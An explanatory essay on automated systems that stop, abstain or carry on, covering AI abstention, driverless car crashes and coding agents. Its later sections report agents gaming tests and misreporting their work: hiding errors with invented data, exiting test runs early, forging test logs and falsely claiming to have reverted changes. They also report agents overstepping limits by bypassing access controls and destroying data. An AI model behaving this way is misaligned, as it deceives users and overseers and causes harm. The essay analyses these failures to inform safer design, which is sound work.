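
### When the system abstains too often

A model can avoid every error by refusing every question, so an error rate means little without the abstention rate. Suppose one system answers 95 out of 100 questions and gets 9 of them wrong, while another answers only 30 and gets them all right. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.1 for an abstention, the first system's total is 9.5 and the second's is 7, so the second is better. If the penalty for an abstention is 0.2, the totals are 10 and 14, and the first system is better.

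The right threshold therefore depends on what happens after the system declines. A wrong answer about a drug dose can kill someone, while a doctor who gets no answer can look the dose up. Someone who wants ideas for a birthday present loses little from a bad suggestion and gains nothing if the system declines. Kalai and colleagues accept that the penalty for an error should ideally reflect the harm it could do, but they consider this impractical because the harm depends on the problem and the user. They prefer to state a threshold in the instructions, even a somewhat arbitrary one. Testers can then raise the threshold and check whether the model abstains more often and makes fewer errors.

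The models tested in AbstentionBench were usually right when they abstained, so excessive abstention was not their main problem. This suggests that developers could have made them more cautious without losing many good answers. Models could begin to abstain too often if developers start to reward abstention heavily, so developers need to include answerable questions in their tests, as Kirichenko and colleagues did.

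A system can also do better than a flat refusal by giving the part of the answer it is sure of, such as "sometime in autumn" for a birthday, or by asking for the missing fact. For the dog's owner, "How much does she weigh?" is much more useful than "I don't know", and it delays the answer by a few seconds. Asking for help is less convenient for a driverless car, which may be blocking a road while it waits for the reply.

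## Driverless cars that stop and driverless cars that carry on

Unlike Ariane 5, which had no safe state in flight, a driverless car can nearly always stop. But a stopped car may block a fire engine, or another driver may run into it. If the car moves out of the way, it may hit someone its sensors have missed.

### The minimal risk condition

Standards for automated driving call the safe state a "minimal risk condition". The best-known definition comes from SAE International, an engineering association. Stanford CIS (2022), a research centre at Stanford Law School, describes the condition as basically a stop "when a given trip cannot or should not be continued". At the highest levels of automation, the software must reach this state without a human driver.

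The term "minimal risk condition" suggests more safety than its definition requires. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, even if another option would reduce it further.

The right way to stop also varies. BSI's *Minimal risk condition*, an entry in a British standards vocabulary, gives two examples. A car on a motorway with a minor sensor fault might pull onto the hard shoulder and brake gently. A slow city shuttle with a damaged forward lidar (a laser distance sensor) might halt at once. Swapping these responses would be dangerous, because a sudden halt on a motorway could cause a rear-end crash, and a shuttle that can't detect what is ahead shouldn't cross a cycle lane to reach the kerb.

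ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024) classifies several manoeuvres, the simplest being a straight stop and a stop within the lane, and gives principles for choosing among the manoeuvres. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes proposed United Nations guidance under which the rules specify when a car must reach a minimal risk condition but not how, so the software has to choose the method, often just after it has misinterpreted its surroundings.

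The five questions are harder to answer for a driverless car than for a proof checker or a telephone switch. The software can detect a broken sensor but often can't detect that it has mistaken a person for something else. Such a mistake spreads to the predicted paths and the braking. Whether there is a safe state depends on the traffic. A remote helper can advise a stopped car, but nobody can repair a fault in the last second before a collision. Finally, the car can kill someone either by making a wrong manoeuvre or by failing to make one.

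### When to brake

Suppose a needless emergency stop has a cost of 1, to allow for the risk of injuring a passenger or a driver behind, and failing to brake for a real hazard has a cost of 1,000. If the hazard is real with probability *p*, braking has an expected cost of 1 − *p* and carrying on has an expected cost of 1,000*p*. The two are equal when *p* is 1/1,001, so the car should brake whenever the probability is above about 0.1%. In general, if a needless stop costs *c* and a missed hazard costs *h*, the threshold is

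*c*/(*c* + *h*).

The threshold depends on the harm done by each of the two mistakes, as in Chow's rule for declining to answer. If a lorry is following closely and the harm from a needless stop is set at 50, the threshold rises to about 4.8%.

A threshold of 0.1% is uncomfortable for developers, because a car that brakes for hazards just above it will be wrong about 999 times in 1,000. It is tempting to have the software wait a moment to make sure. Suppose that waiting one second always reveals whether the hazard is real, but that braking a second late only softens the collision, which then costs 400. The expected costs are:

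| Chance that the hazard is real | Brake now | Wait one second | Carry on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 4 | 10 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 200 | 500 |

Waiting is best only when the chance is below about 0.25%. Above that, the car should brake first and find out afterwards.

### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car that Uber had fitted with its own driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was travelling at about 45 mph with one operator on board, who was supposed to watch the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, reconstructed what the software recorded:

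| Seconds before impact | What the software classified her as | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not into the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Along the next lane or nowhere |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
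| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using the woman's earlier positions to predict her path, so it never detected that she had been moving steadily across the road for several seconds. It also never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design didn't allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

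The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and began what Uber called "action suppression", a one-second period in which it didn't brake while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber had added this delay because false alarms might cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. The software didn't alert the operator when the delay began. When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the software couldn't avoid the collision within its braking limits. Uber hadn't designed the software to brake fully just to make a collision less severe, so it sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

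The delay clearly made the crash worse, but the discarded positions probably mattered more. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres away. Immediate braking at the software's limit of 7 metres per second squared would have reduced the impact speed to about 18 mph, but Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up, and under that limit the car would still have hit her at more than 30 mph. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 metres away. If the software had predicted her path correctly, the car could have stopped in about 62 metres, even with the one-second delay and the gradual build-up.

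Uber's software classified the pedestrian as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and carried on despite the inconsistency. It could have treated the changes as a sign that it didn't understand what was ahead, and slowed down. Instead, each time it changed the label, it discarded the tracking history that would have shown where she was going.

Uber also assumed that the operator would catch what the software missed. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. According to the NTSB, she had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, a typical effect of trusting automation too much. A warning when the emergency began would have given her one more second, which may not have been enough.

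Volvo's emergency braking was switched off while Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, and its system avoided a collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so these figures are optimistic, but the system would have been a second check that didn't depend on Uber's classifications. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's system available during tests and put a second operator in each car. It also changed its software to keep an object's history when its label changed, and to brake as hard as its limits allowed even when braking could only make a collision less severe.

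### San Francisco, 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco with no operator on board. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, combined the timelines from two investigations that Cruise had commissioned:

1. The woman entered the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before the car hit her. Braking immediately would have avoided the collision, but the software sent its first braking command about half a second later.
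2. The car hit her at 18.6 mph, and its left front wheel ran over her.
3. The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. The software had wrongly recorded a collision from the side.
4. About a twentieth of a second later, the car began to pull over with the woman trapped underneath.
5. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), at up to 7.7 mph. Her body made a wheel slip, and the software responded to the slip by bringing the car to a halt.

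If the wheel had not slipped, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet. It had no good reason to move, because it was already in the lane next to the kerb. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that an engineering review found the software had failed to recognise this. The woman's legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but the software never identified them.

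Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the company's software chose between pulling over and staying put according to the type of collision, including the location and apparent severity of the impact. This is reasonable, since a car with a scraped door shouldn't block a lane for half an hour. But it depends on the software identifying the collision correctly, using the same sensors and tracking that had just lost sight of a pedestrian.

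The formula for braking also works for pulling over. If blocking a lane for a few minutes does 1 unit of harm and moving with someone trapped underneath does 10,000, the car should move only if the chance that someone is there is below about 1 in 10,000. The software had made the car brake for an unidentified object because it might be a person. After the car drove over the object, the software had nowhere near enough evidence to put the chance that low.

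Koopman argues that after a collision, a car should wait briefly for a remote helper before it moves. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds, but it was already pulling over. He suggests Cruise may have made its cars quick to move because people had criticised them for getting stranded and blocking traffic. That criticism was legitimate, but waiting a minute after a serious collision would add little to the disruption the collision already causes.

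Cruise estimated that the fault could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over five million miles. At those rates, a fleet has a 61% to 95% chance of driving five million miles without such a collision, so Cruise could learn little about the risk from its earlier record. The company recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless units and wrote an update that would have kept the car still.

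Cruise's own reporting also failed. A law firm's report that Cruise (2024) filed with a state regulator found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met with officials the day after the accident. In those meetings, staff played or tried to play a video of the whole accident, but poor internet connections disrupted several showings, and in most meetings nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which learned of the dragging from another agency, suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. Cruise eventually stopped operating.

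### San Francisco, 2025

Koopman's advice to wait for remote help suits a collision, which usually involves one driverless car. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and put out the traffic lights there. Many cars belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, sent requests for help at the same time. Jacobs reports in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* that more than 130,000 customers lost power and that Waymo had more than 800 cars in the Bay Area.

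Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a car may also request confirmation from staff that its choice is the safest. Waymo introduced these checks in its early days, out of caution, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. During this larger power cut, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, but their many requests created a backlog. Some cars stood waiting for an answer and added to the congestion.

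At 5:46 p.m. Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive about a car that was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Waymo paused its service at 6 p.m. and told its cars to pull over or return to base, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). A city supervisor later said that stalled cars had also hindered emergency vehicles on their way to the substation.

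CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports 63 cases of cars stopped in junctions. That is less than 1% of the number of successful crossings, 7,000, although the true number may be higher. A Waymo lawyer told a state hearing in January 2026 that the number of stalled cars was a trade secret, according to SFist's *Waymo Safety Concerns During Emergencies Being Discussed In SF Hearing* (2026).

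### A cautious rule applied by a whole fleet

Waymo has about 70 people on duty at any time to help all its cars. Suppose each person can answer one request a minute, and on an ordinary day 2,500 cars each request help once an hour. About 42 requests then arrive each minute, fewer than the 70 the staff can answer.

Suppose that 800 cars are in a blackout, and each needs an answer from the staff after every four minutes of driving. The cars begin by sending 200 requests a minute, but the staff can answer only 70, even if they ignore the rest of the fleet. The queue grows until so many cars are standing still that the rest send only 70 requests a minute. By then, 280 cars are moving and 520 are stationary, and each stop lasts more than seven minutes instead of the one minute it would last with enough staff.

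These request rates are invented, but they show why tests on one car would miss the problem. A car that pauses for a minute at a confusing junction does little harm, and the check may prevent a crash. Waymo's rule was that a car should stop and request a check if its software was unsure about a dark junction. This relied on the assumption that cars in different places would be unsure at different times. A majority vote among the 101 judges is useless for a similar reason when they all fall for the same trap.

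Stopping also does more harm as more cars stop. One stationary car delays the drivers behind it, while several can close a junction. Stanford CIS notes that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, so staff might have to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. The value of *c* in the braking formula therefore depends on how many cars are stopping. If the harm from a needless stop is 1 on a normal day and 50 when cars are stopping across the whole district, a threshold that was right for one car is far too low for the fleet.

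CBS News reported instead that the cars lost contact with Waymo because the mobile network failed. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS that the cars could have pulled over without a connection, but that regulators had required one. Waymo's account doesn't mention lost connections. Both causes may have contributed, and more staff would fix only the one Waymo describes.

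Waymo's main remedy was to send its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. Many cars running into the same problem at once overloaded the staff, but it also makes a power cut easier to identify. If one car finds a traffic light dark, its camera may be at fault, but if 50 cars find 50 lights dark in one district, the power is almost certainly out. This remedy only covers power cuts, so cars also need a response to any unanswered request, such as pulling over before the junction if no reply arrives within 30 seconds.

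### Rules and restrictions in 2026

California's two regulators of driverless taxis, the DMV and the Public Utilities Commission, looked into the blackout. The DMV also began drafting rules to hold remote drivers to high standards of safety and responsiveness, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, said companies should have to keep backup remote operations for a catastrophic failure. Koopman wanted them to prove that they could handle an earthquake. His demand seems more important, because an earthquake could block roads and cut off the mobile network, and a backup call centre would then be as unreachable as the main one.

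Waymo said it had updated its software to prevent a repeat. At a City Hall hearing in March, it also took responsibility for city agencies' difficulty reaching it during the blackout. But its cars were involved in gridlock again during the Fourth of July celebrations. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that Lurie then asked the state for standards covering major events and emergencies. Later that month, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) described proposed federal standards meant to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews.

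Waymo defends its cars by saying they are much less likely than human drivers to cause crashes with serious injuries. Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, contrasts this with a CNN investigation that found disrupted emergency responses and close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. Waymo's figures could be right and still leave out the danger that worries the city. An average over millions of ordinary miles barely reflects a few hours in which hundreds of cars fail together, and it doesn't count people whom a delayed ambulance reaches too late.

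In November, the DMV ordered Waymo to stop driving on California's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard". KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) quotes the company as saying the order followed encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. The restriction will last until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

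This response was narrower than the 2023 suspension of Cruise's whole driverless permit. It resembles graceful degradation, since it removes the function that the DMV considers dangerous and leaves Waymo's service on city streets running. It makes sense to be strict on freeways. Traffic is fast and roadworks may leave no hard shoulder, so a car that can't interpret the lanes ahead may have nowhere safe to stop.

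## Coding agents that hide errors

Coding agents are language models that can edit files, run commands and tests, and use the results to decide what to do next. They are useful partly because they tolerate vague requests and misspelt names. But many of the programs they write should be strict, and agents sometimes make these tolerant too, by adding code that hides an error instead of reporting it. An agent's mistake may do no harm until somebody runs the program months later.

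### One missing column, two programs

Suppose a clinic keeps vaccines in a fridge that must not get warmer than 8°C. A thermometer saves its readings to a file, and a short Python program checks the column called "temp":

```
import csv

readings = []
for row in csv.DictReader(open("fridge.csv")):
    readings.append(float(row["temp"]))

print("Too warm" if max(readings) > 8 else "OK")
```

If the readings are 4, 5 and 12 degrees, the program prints "Too warm". Then the clinic buys a new thermometer, which names the column "temp_c". Python stops the program with the message `KeyError: 'temp'`, and someone has to correct one word. If the clinic asks a coding agent to get rid of the error, the agent may write this instead:

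```
import csv

readings = []
for row in csv.DictReader(open("fridge.csv")):
    try:
        readings.append(float(row["temp"]))
    except KeyError:
        readings.append(0.0)

print("Too warm" if max(readings) > 8 else "OK")
```

The new version runs to the end, but it replaces every reading it can't find with zero. The highest reading is then zero, so the program prints "OK" while the vaccines spoil. The two versions give the same results on files from the old thermometer, so a test that uses only those files won't reveal the difference.

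The fridge program is close to a proof checker on the five questions. Python detects the missing column exactly. The invented zeros would spread into any report or chart that used them. Stopping is safe if somebody sees the message, because the staff can read the thermometer themselves. A programmer can repair the fault in a minute. A false "OK" could lead a nurse to inject a useless vaccine, which is far worse than no answer. Failure-oblivious computing also invents values, but it does so to keep a server running through an attack, whereas the clinic gains nothing from a check that runs without data.

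### Twiss's impossible task

Jamie Twiss runs Carrington Labs, a company that builds risk models for lenders. In *AI Coding Assistants Are Getting Worse*, a January 2026 opinion article in IEEE Spectrum, he described a test with a similar missing column. His program loaded a table and was meant to add 1 to each value in a column called "index_value", but the table had no such column. He sent Python's error message to nine versions of ChatGPT and asked each to fix the error and return only the finished code.

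The task was impossible, because no change to the code could supply the missing data. A good answer would refuse, or help Twiss find out what had happened to the column. He ran ten trials with each model. Three of the models behaved quite differently:

| Model | Responses in ten trials |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Three explained that the column was probably missing, six added code that would report the problem, and one repeated the original program. |
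| GPT-4.1 | Nine listed the table's columns and suggested checking for the missing one. |
| GPT-5 | All ten used each row's position in the table in place of the missing value. |

GPT-5's code ran every time, but the numbers it produced were unrelated to the data Twiss had asked for. He repeated the test on Anthropic's Claude models and reported the same trend. The older models more or less gave up, while the newer ones sometimes solved the problem and sometimes hid it.

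Ten trials are enough to show that GPT-5 did this often, since a model that did it half the time would produce ten in a row in only about one of every 1,000 sets of ten trials. The use of a single task is a bigger weakness than the small number of trials. Python's usual software for tables calls the row labels the index, so the column name "index_value" strongly suggests the substitution that GPT-5 made. A missing column called "blood_pressure" might have produced other results. Twiss also told the models not to add commentary, which ruled out the most helpful reply, and he gave GPT-4 credit for three answers that broke this instruction. He classified the answers himself, and newer models have since replaced the ones he tested. The test is good evidence that a leading model could hide an error very consistently, but it only weakly supports the claim in his title.

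### A fix that emptied the output

In December 2025, *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, by the security company Trail of Bits, described a similar case in real software. Trail of Bits makes Vendetect, a program that finds code copied from one collection to another. A developer who suspected that someone had copied his work ran Vendetect, and it crashed. He asked Claude for help.

Claude blamed the crash on a function that calls itself repeatedly, which can exhaust a Python program's memory for unfinished calls. It rewrote the function and submitted the new code with a detailed explanation. Vendetect's author, who had written the function months earlier, had to review the change and found the explanation plausible. The new code no longer crashed when he ran it, but its output was empty and the program's own tests failed.

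The real cause was two of the developer's files, whose names differed only in a capital letter. macOS normally treats such names as the same, so Git, the tool that manages the files' history, reported an error. Vendetect displayed that error, followed by a long technical trace, but had been working correctly. Because of the way Git organises its data, the suspect function could never call itself more than a few times, so Claude had guarded against a problem that couldn't occur.

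An empty report is a particularly bad failure for a plagiarism detector because a user could easily conclude that nobody had copied anything. In this case, the tests and a reviewer prevented that. The reviewer checked the output as well as whether the crash had stopped.

### Silent failures in one agent system

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) examines 22 incidents between April and June 2026 in which something failed in a personal assistant while all the automatic indicators stayed green. Wu built and operates the assistant, which runs about 40 scheduled jobs, such as summarising the day's notes, and sends the results to its user's phone. It had 4,286 tests and 827 further checks on its configuration and behaviour.

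Wu sorts the incidents by how the error escaped notice:

| Class | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirks of the operating system | 1 | A badly encoded character killed the monitoring script, which stayed dead for seven days. |
| Wrong assumptions in the design | 4 | A component looked for a file in three places, all of them wrong, and ran without its filter for five days. |
| Errors swallowed or stripped of their cause | 5 | A summary left out every check that had crashed, then reported that all the rules held. |
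| Fabrication | 4 | A language model turned an error message into a news analysis. |
| Skipped steps and blind diagnostic tools | 8 | A new daily job never ran, because nobody had added it to the schedule. |

For months, 67 of the checks did nothing. The program that ran them looked for each check's code in a particular field, but the code for these checks was in a field with a different name. The program ran empty code instead, which can't fail, and recorded a pass. The clinic's second program had the same fault, since it substituted an empty value for a missing field and gave the result "OK".

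In another case, an automated tool inserted the same new line into eight scripts but left out something the line needed, so it caused an error in all eight. A guard caught the error each time and let the script continue without its new validation step, and every test still passed.

Errors can also reach a person and still be useless. For two days running, the evening summary failed with the message "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway". The reason got lost on the way:

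1. The system had stopped using its main language model provider after repeated failures and switched to a backup. The daytime jobs had already used up the backup's free quota, and the backup's reply gave this as the reason.
2. An adapter wrapped the reply in a general 502 error.
3. A proxy passed the error on without reading the text inside it.
4. The summary program kept only the number and its standard description.

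The alert contained nothing that would help anyone fix the failure, although none of these programs hid it and each step was reasonable on its own.

Wu considers fabrication a new class of failure and the most dangerous one. In one incident, a badly encoded character caused a request to fail. The logging code wrote the error message to the same channel as the program's results, so the message ended up in the notes that a language model was about to summarise. The model, which had instructions to look for themes, wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a website where developers share AI models), and the system sent it to the user as an ordinary news item. The most important fix, which took one symbol in the code, was to send diagnostic messages to a separate channel.

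Wu's figures come from one system. Wu and Claude, which helped build the system and drafted the paper, assigned the incidents to classes without an independent check. The study also includes only silent failures that somebody eventually found, so it can't show how often agents fail silently. It is most useful for its detailed histories, which show how several harmless-looking pieces of code can combine to hide an error.

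### Complaints from users

A much larger collection comes from Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, who looked for harm that coding assistants did during ordinary work, with no attacker involved. They gathered 16,586 reports from the public issue trackers of 13 coding models and tools, including Claude Code. Three language models voted on which reports might describe a safety failure, which left 789, and human reviewers confirmed 547. The researchers rated 326 of these as high or critical in severity. The categories that matter most here are:

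| Kind of failure | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Breaking an explicit instruction or constraint | 221 |
| Destroying data or code without permission | 134 |
| Getting round access controls | 100 |
| Claiming, without evidence, to have done something | 86 |
| Forging evidence, such as a test log | 53 |
| Presenting unsafe or unverified work as sound | 50 |

One incident can belong to several categories. Between 86 and 189 incidents, or 16% to 35% of the total, involved a misleading report, depending on how much the last three categories overlap. Al Hasan and Biswas call some of these "deception", but they use the word to describe what the agent wrote and make no claim about its intentions.

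In one report, a developer told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add new code without changing anything that already existed. It changed a configuration file anyway, and the system wouldn't start. When the developer objected, the agent said it had reversed the change, but it hadn't. In another report, an agent set up an expensive database for a tiny set of test data without checking the price or warning the developer. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for a job that should have cost about $30.

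These counts can't be turned into failure rates, because people are more likely to report a deleted project than a small mistake, and nobody counted the tasks that went well. The counts do show that hidden errors are common in the failures users report, and that agents often carry on when they should stop. Persistence helps an agent get past a bug, but it becomes harmful when the obstacle is a limit on what the agent may do, as in the 100 incidents where agents got round access controls.

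### Does training teach models to hide errors?

Twiss blames the way developers train their models. He says he has no inside knowledge, but guesses that models learn from whether users accept their code, and that inexperienced users accept code that runs. *Are AI Code Assistants Getting Better or Worse* (2026), a blog post about his article, compares this to the old programmers' saying "garbage in, garbage out". If users can't tell that the code is bad, they will approve it, which teaches the model to write more bad code.

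The incentive is similar to that of benchmarks that reward guessing over saying "I don't know". If a developer rewards a model whenever its code runs and passes the tests, the model gets no reward for stopping on an impossible task, but it can get the reward by inventing the missing data if the tests don't check for that.

Experiments show that such rewards can have this effect. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes a model at OpenAI that was learning to program by trial and error. The developers rewarded it for passing tests, intending to reward working code, but it learned to hide that its code didn't work. It discovered that it could end the test program early with the signal that normally means success, so that the remaining tests never ran, and it then did this wherever it could.

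Finished models behave in similar ways. For *ImpossibleBench* (2025), Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini altered the tests in existing coding benchmarks so that they contradicted the written instructions. The right response was to follow the instructions and fail, or to point out the contradiction. On one set of problems, GPT-5 got the tests to pass 76% of the time. This evidence is much broader than Twiss's single column, but it doesn't explain why the model behaves this way. Clearer instructions and an explicit option to stop and ask for help both reduced the cheating, which suggests that the models could often recognise the conflict.

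Twiss's explanation looks broadly right, since rewards for passing tests can teach a model to hide failures. His claim that inexperienced users have spoiled the training data is still a guess, because only the companies know how much their training relies on whether users accept code.

Training on rewards also can't be the whole explanation. Trail of Bits attributes Claude's mistake to missing context. Claude didn't take into account that the function could call itself only a few times, as a programmer new to the code might not. In Wu's fabricated news item, the model used its notes as intended, and the fault was in the code that put an error message among them. One of the four fabrications came from an ordinary backup script rather than a language model. When a weekly review failed, the script sent out leftover headings as if they were the review and recorded that a language model had written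 it. People were writing programs like that long before coding agents existed, and models learn from their code.

Passing tests is also a poor measure of long-term software quality. TechRadar's *What AI coding benchmarks still miss about software quality* describes SlopCodeBench, a benchmark in which agents have to keep extending their own programs as the requirements change. Duplicated or redundant code increased in about 90% of runs. In 80% of runs, more of the program's complexity ended up in functions that were already too complicated. These results aren't direct evidence about training, but they mean that a reward based on current tests doesn't penalize damage that will make later errors harder to find.

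### Where defensive code belongs

Programs should still catch some errors. Data from outside a program is often wrong in ways that its programmer can't prevent, and crashing at every bad record would make many programs useless. After rejecting Claude's change, Vendetect's author made the program recognise file names that differ only in capitalisation and print a clear message about them. Vendetect still can't analyse those files on a Mac, but the user can now see why.

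The best place for such code is where outside data enters the program. There the programmer knows what the data should look like and can decide how to handle each deviation. The clinic's program could accept both "temp" and "temp_c", since both thermometers measure in degrees Celsius, and stop with an explanation if it finds neither. The rest of the program can then assume it has real temperatures. If every later function also substitutes its own value for a missing one, nobody can tell which numbers came from the thermometer.

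Whether a program can safely skip a bad record depends on what it calculates. If one temperature reading in 1,000 is unreadable, a program that computes the average can leave it out and mention this in its report, because one reading hardly affects the average. A program that looks for the highest temperature can't safely skip it, because the unreadable value may be the highest. A default value is harmless if it means the same thing as the missing value would have, such as a blank field for someone with no middle name. But a program that records an unknown temperature as zero degrees destroys information, because zero is also a real temperature.

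Trail of Bits points out that a request to "add error handling" could mean catching errors, validating the input, returning error codes or writing to a log, and that a model may do something different each time. Someone who wants the program to stop when a column is missing should therefore say so in the request.

A language model's output is outside data too. One of Wu's programs read each item from a model as exactly three lines. The model occasionally left a line out, which shifted everything after it, and users received messages whose title was a row of separator marks. Labelling each field would have let the program detect that one was missing. Wu now prohibits identifying fields by position.

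### Free generation, strict types

A language model can write code freely if a strict check controls which code runs, much as a proof checker does for a model that searches for proofs. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents such a system, built in Scala, a programming language with strict types. A type states what kind of value something is, such as a whole number, a piece of text or a list of dates.

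With LACUNA, a programmer leaves a gap in a program, describes the task in ordinary words and states the type of result that the gap must produce. When the program reaches the gap:

1. A language model receives the description, the required type and the surrounding code, and writes code to fill the gap.
2. The compiler checks all of this code as if the programmer had written it there. Every name must exist, and every value must have the right type.
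3. If the code passes, it runs.
4. If it fails, none of it runs. The model receives the compiler's error messages and tries again, up to a fixed number of times. After that, the program gets an error that it has to deal with.

Zhao and colleagues give the example of an account with a balance of 100. The model has to subtract 50 and return the new balance as a number, but it writes code that subtracts 50 and returns a sentence. LACUNA rejects the code before it runs, so the balance stays at 100. If the code had run and then failed, the balance would already be 50, and a second attempt could reduce it to zero.

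On a set of difficult search questions, the compiler rejected 8.6% of the code that one model wrote, and the model needed an average of 0.7 retries per question. Strictness seems to have lowered the success rate on a different benchmark, which simulates customer service. A model solved 76.0% of the 392 tasks with LACUNA and 90.0% when it called its tools in the ordinary way. The paper's abstract describes this as "on par", which understates a gap of about 55 tasks. Part of the difference may come from the language, since models have probably seen much less Scala than Python. A weaker model had 89% of its code rejected on one group of tasks and made little progress, though its failures were visible.

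The paper also warns that "well-typed is not correct", as one of its own examples shows. A user tells the agent to remember that a team meeting is on Friday at 3 p.m., then asks it to remind a colleague, Alice. The model's code searches the agent's memory for the meeting and, if it finds nothing, uses "TBD" as the time. The compiler accepts "TBD" because it is text, as the type requires. But the agent saved the meeting as "team-sync" and searches for "team sync". If the search needs an exact match, Alice will get a reminder that the meeting is "TBD", and the user won't know that anything went wrong.

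Scala's types did force the model to account for a search that finds nothing, but they couldn't make it choose a good response, and neither can Cloudflare's ban on `.unwrap()`. A programmer could rule out "TBD" by requiring a real date and time as the result, although the model could still invent one. Tests can catch some of the remaining problems. A test for the clinic's program should supply a file without a temperature column and require the program to stop with an error. The agent shouldn't be able to alter such tests, because changing a test may be easier than passing it. Al Hasan and Biswas mention an agent that dealt with failing tests by disabling security code.

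### Keeping the cause and testing the checks

Strict checks are more useful if their messages explain what went wrong. LACUNA's retries work because the model receives the compiler's full explanation, not just a rejection. Wu drew a similar lesson from the 502 error and now requires every layer to pass on the original cause. With that rule, the evening alert could have read "Summary failed: no language model available: backup provider's free quota exhausted", and the user would have known what to do. In Python, the standard way to do this is to raise a new error "from" the old one, which keeps both. Programmers still need to remove passwords and private data from such messages, and to keep the messages out of any text that a language model will treat as facts.

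A check also has to be able to fail, so Wu tests each new one by causing the fault it should detect, confirming that it raises an alarm, and then undoing the fault. For the clinic, this would mean renaming the column in a copy of the file and running the program. The clinic's second program would still print "OK", which would expose its flaw within seconds. Wu found the 67 empty checks after a new check failed to react to a deliberate fault.

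This method works only for faults that somebody has thought of. Wu reviewed 15 of the incidents and found that the checks in place beforehand would have fully prevented none of them, mostly because nobody had thought to check for what went wrong. The checks added afterwards would at least partly prevent 13 of the 15 from happening again. People found about 70% of the silent failures by reading what the system had sent and noticing something odd, such as a summary that seemed shallow or an analysis that never arrived. Wu now spends half an hour a week reading the output as an ordinary user would, with a rule against writing code during that time.
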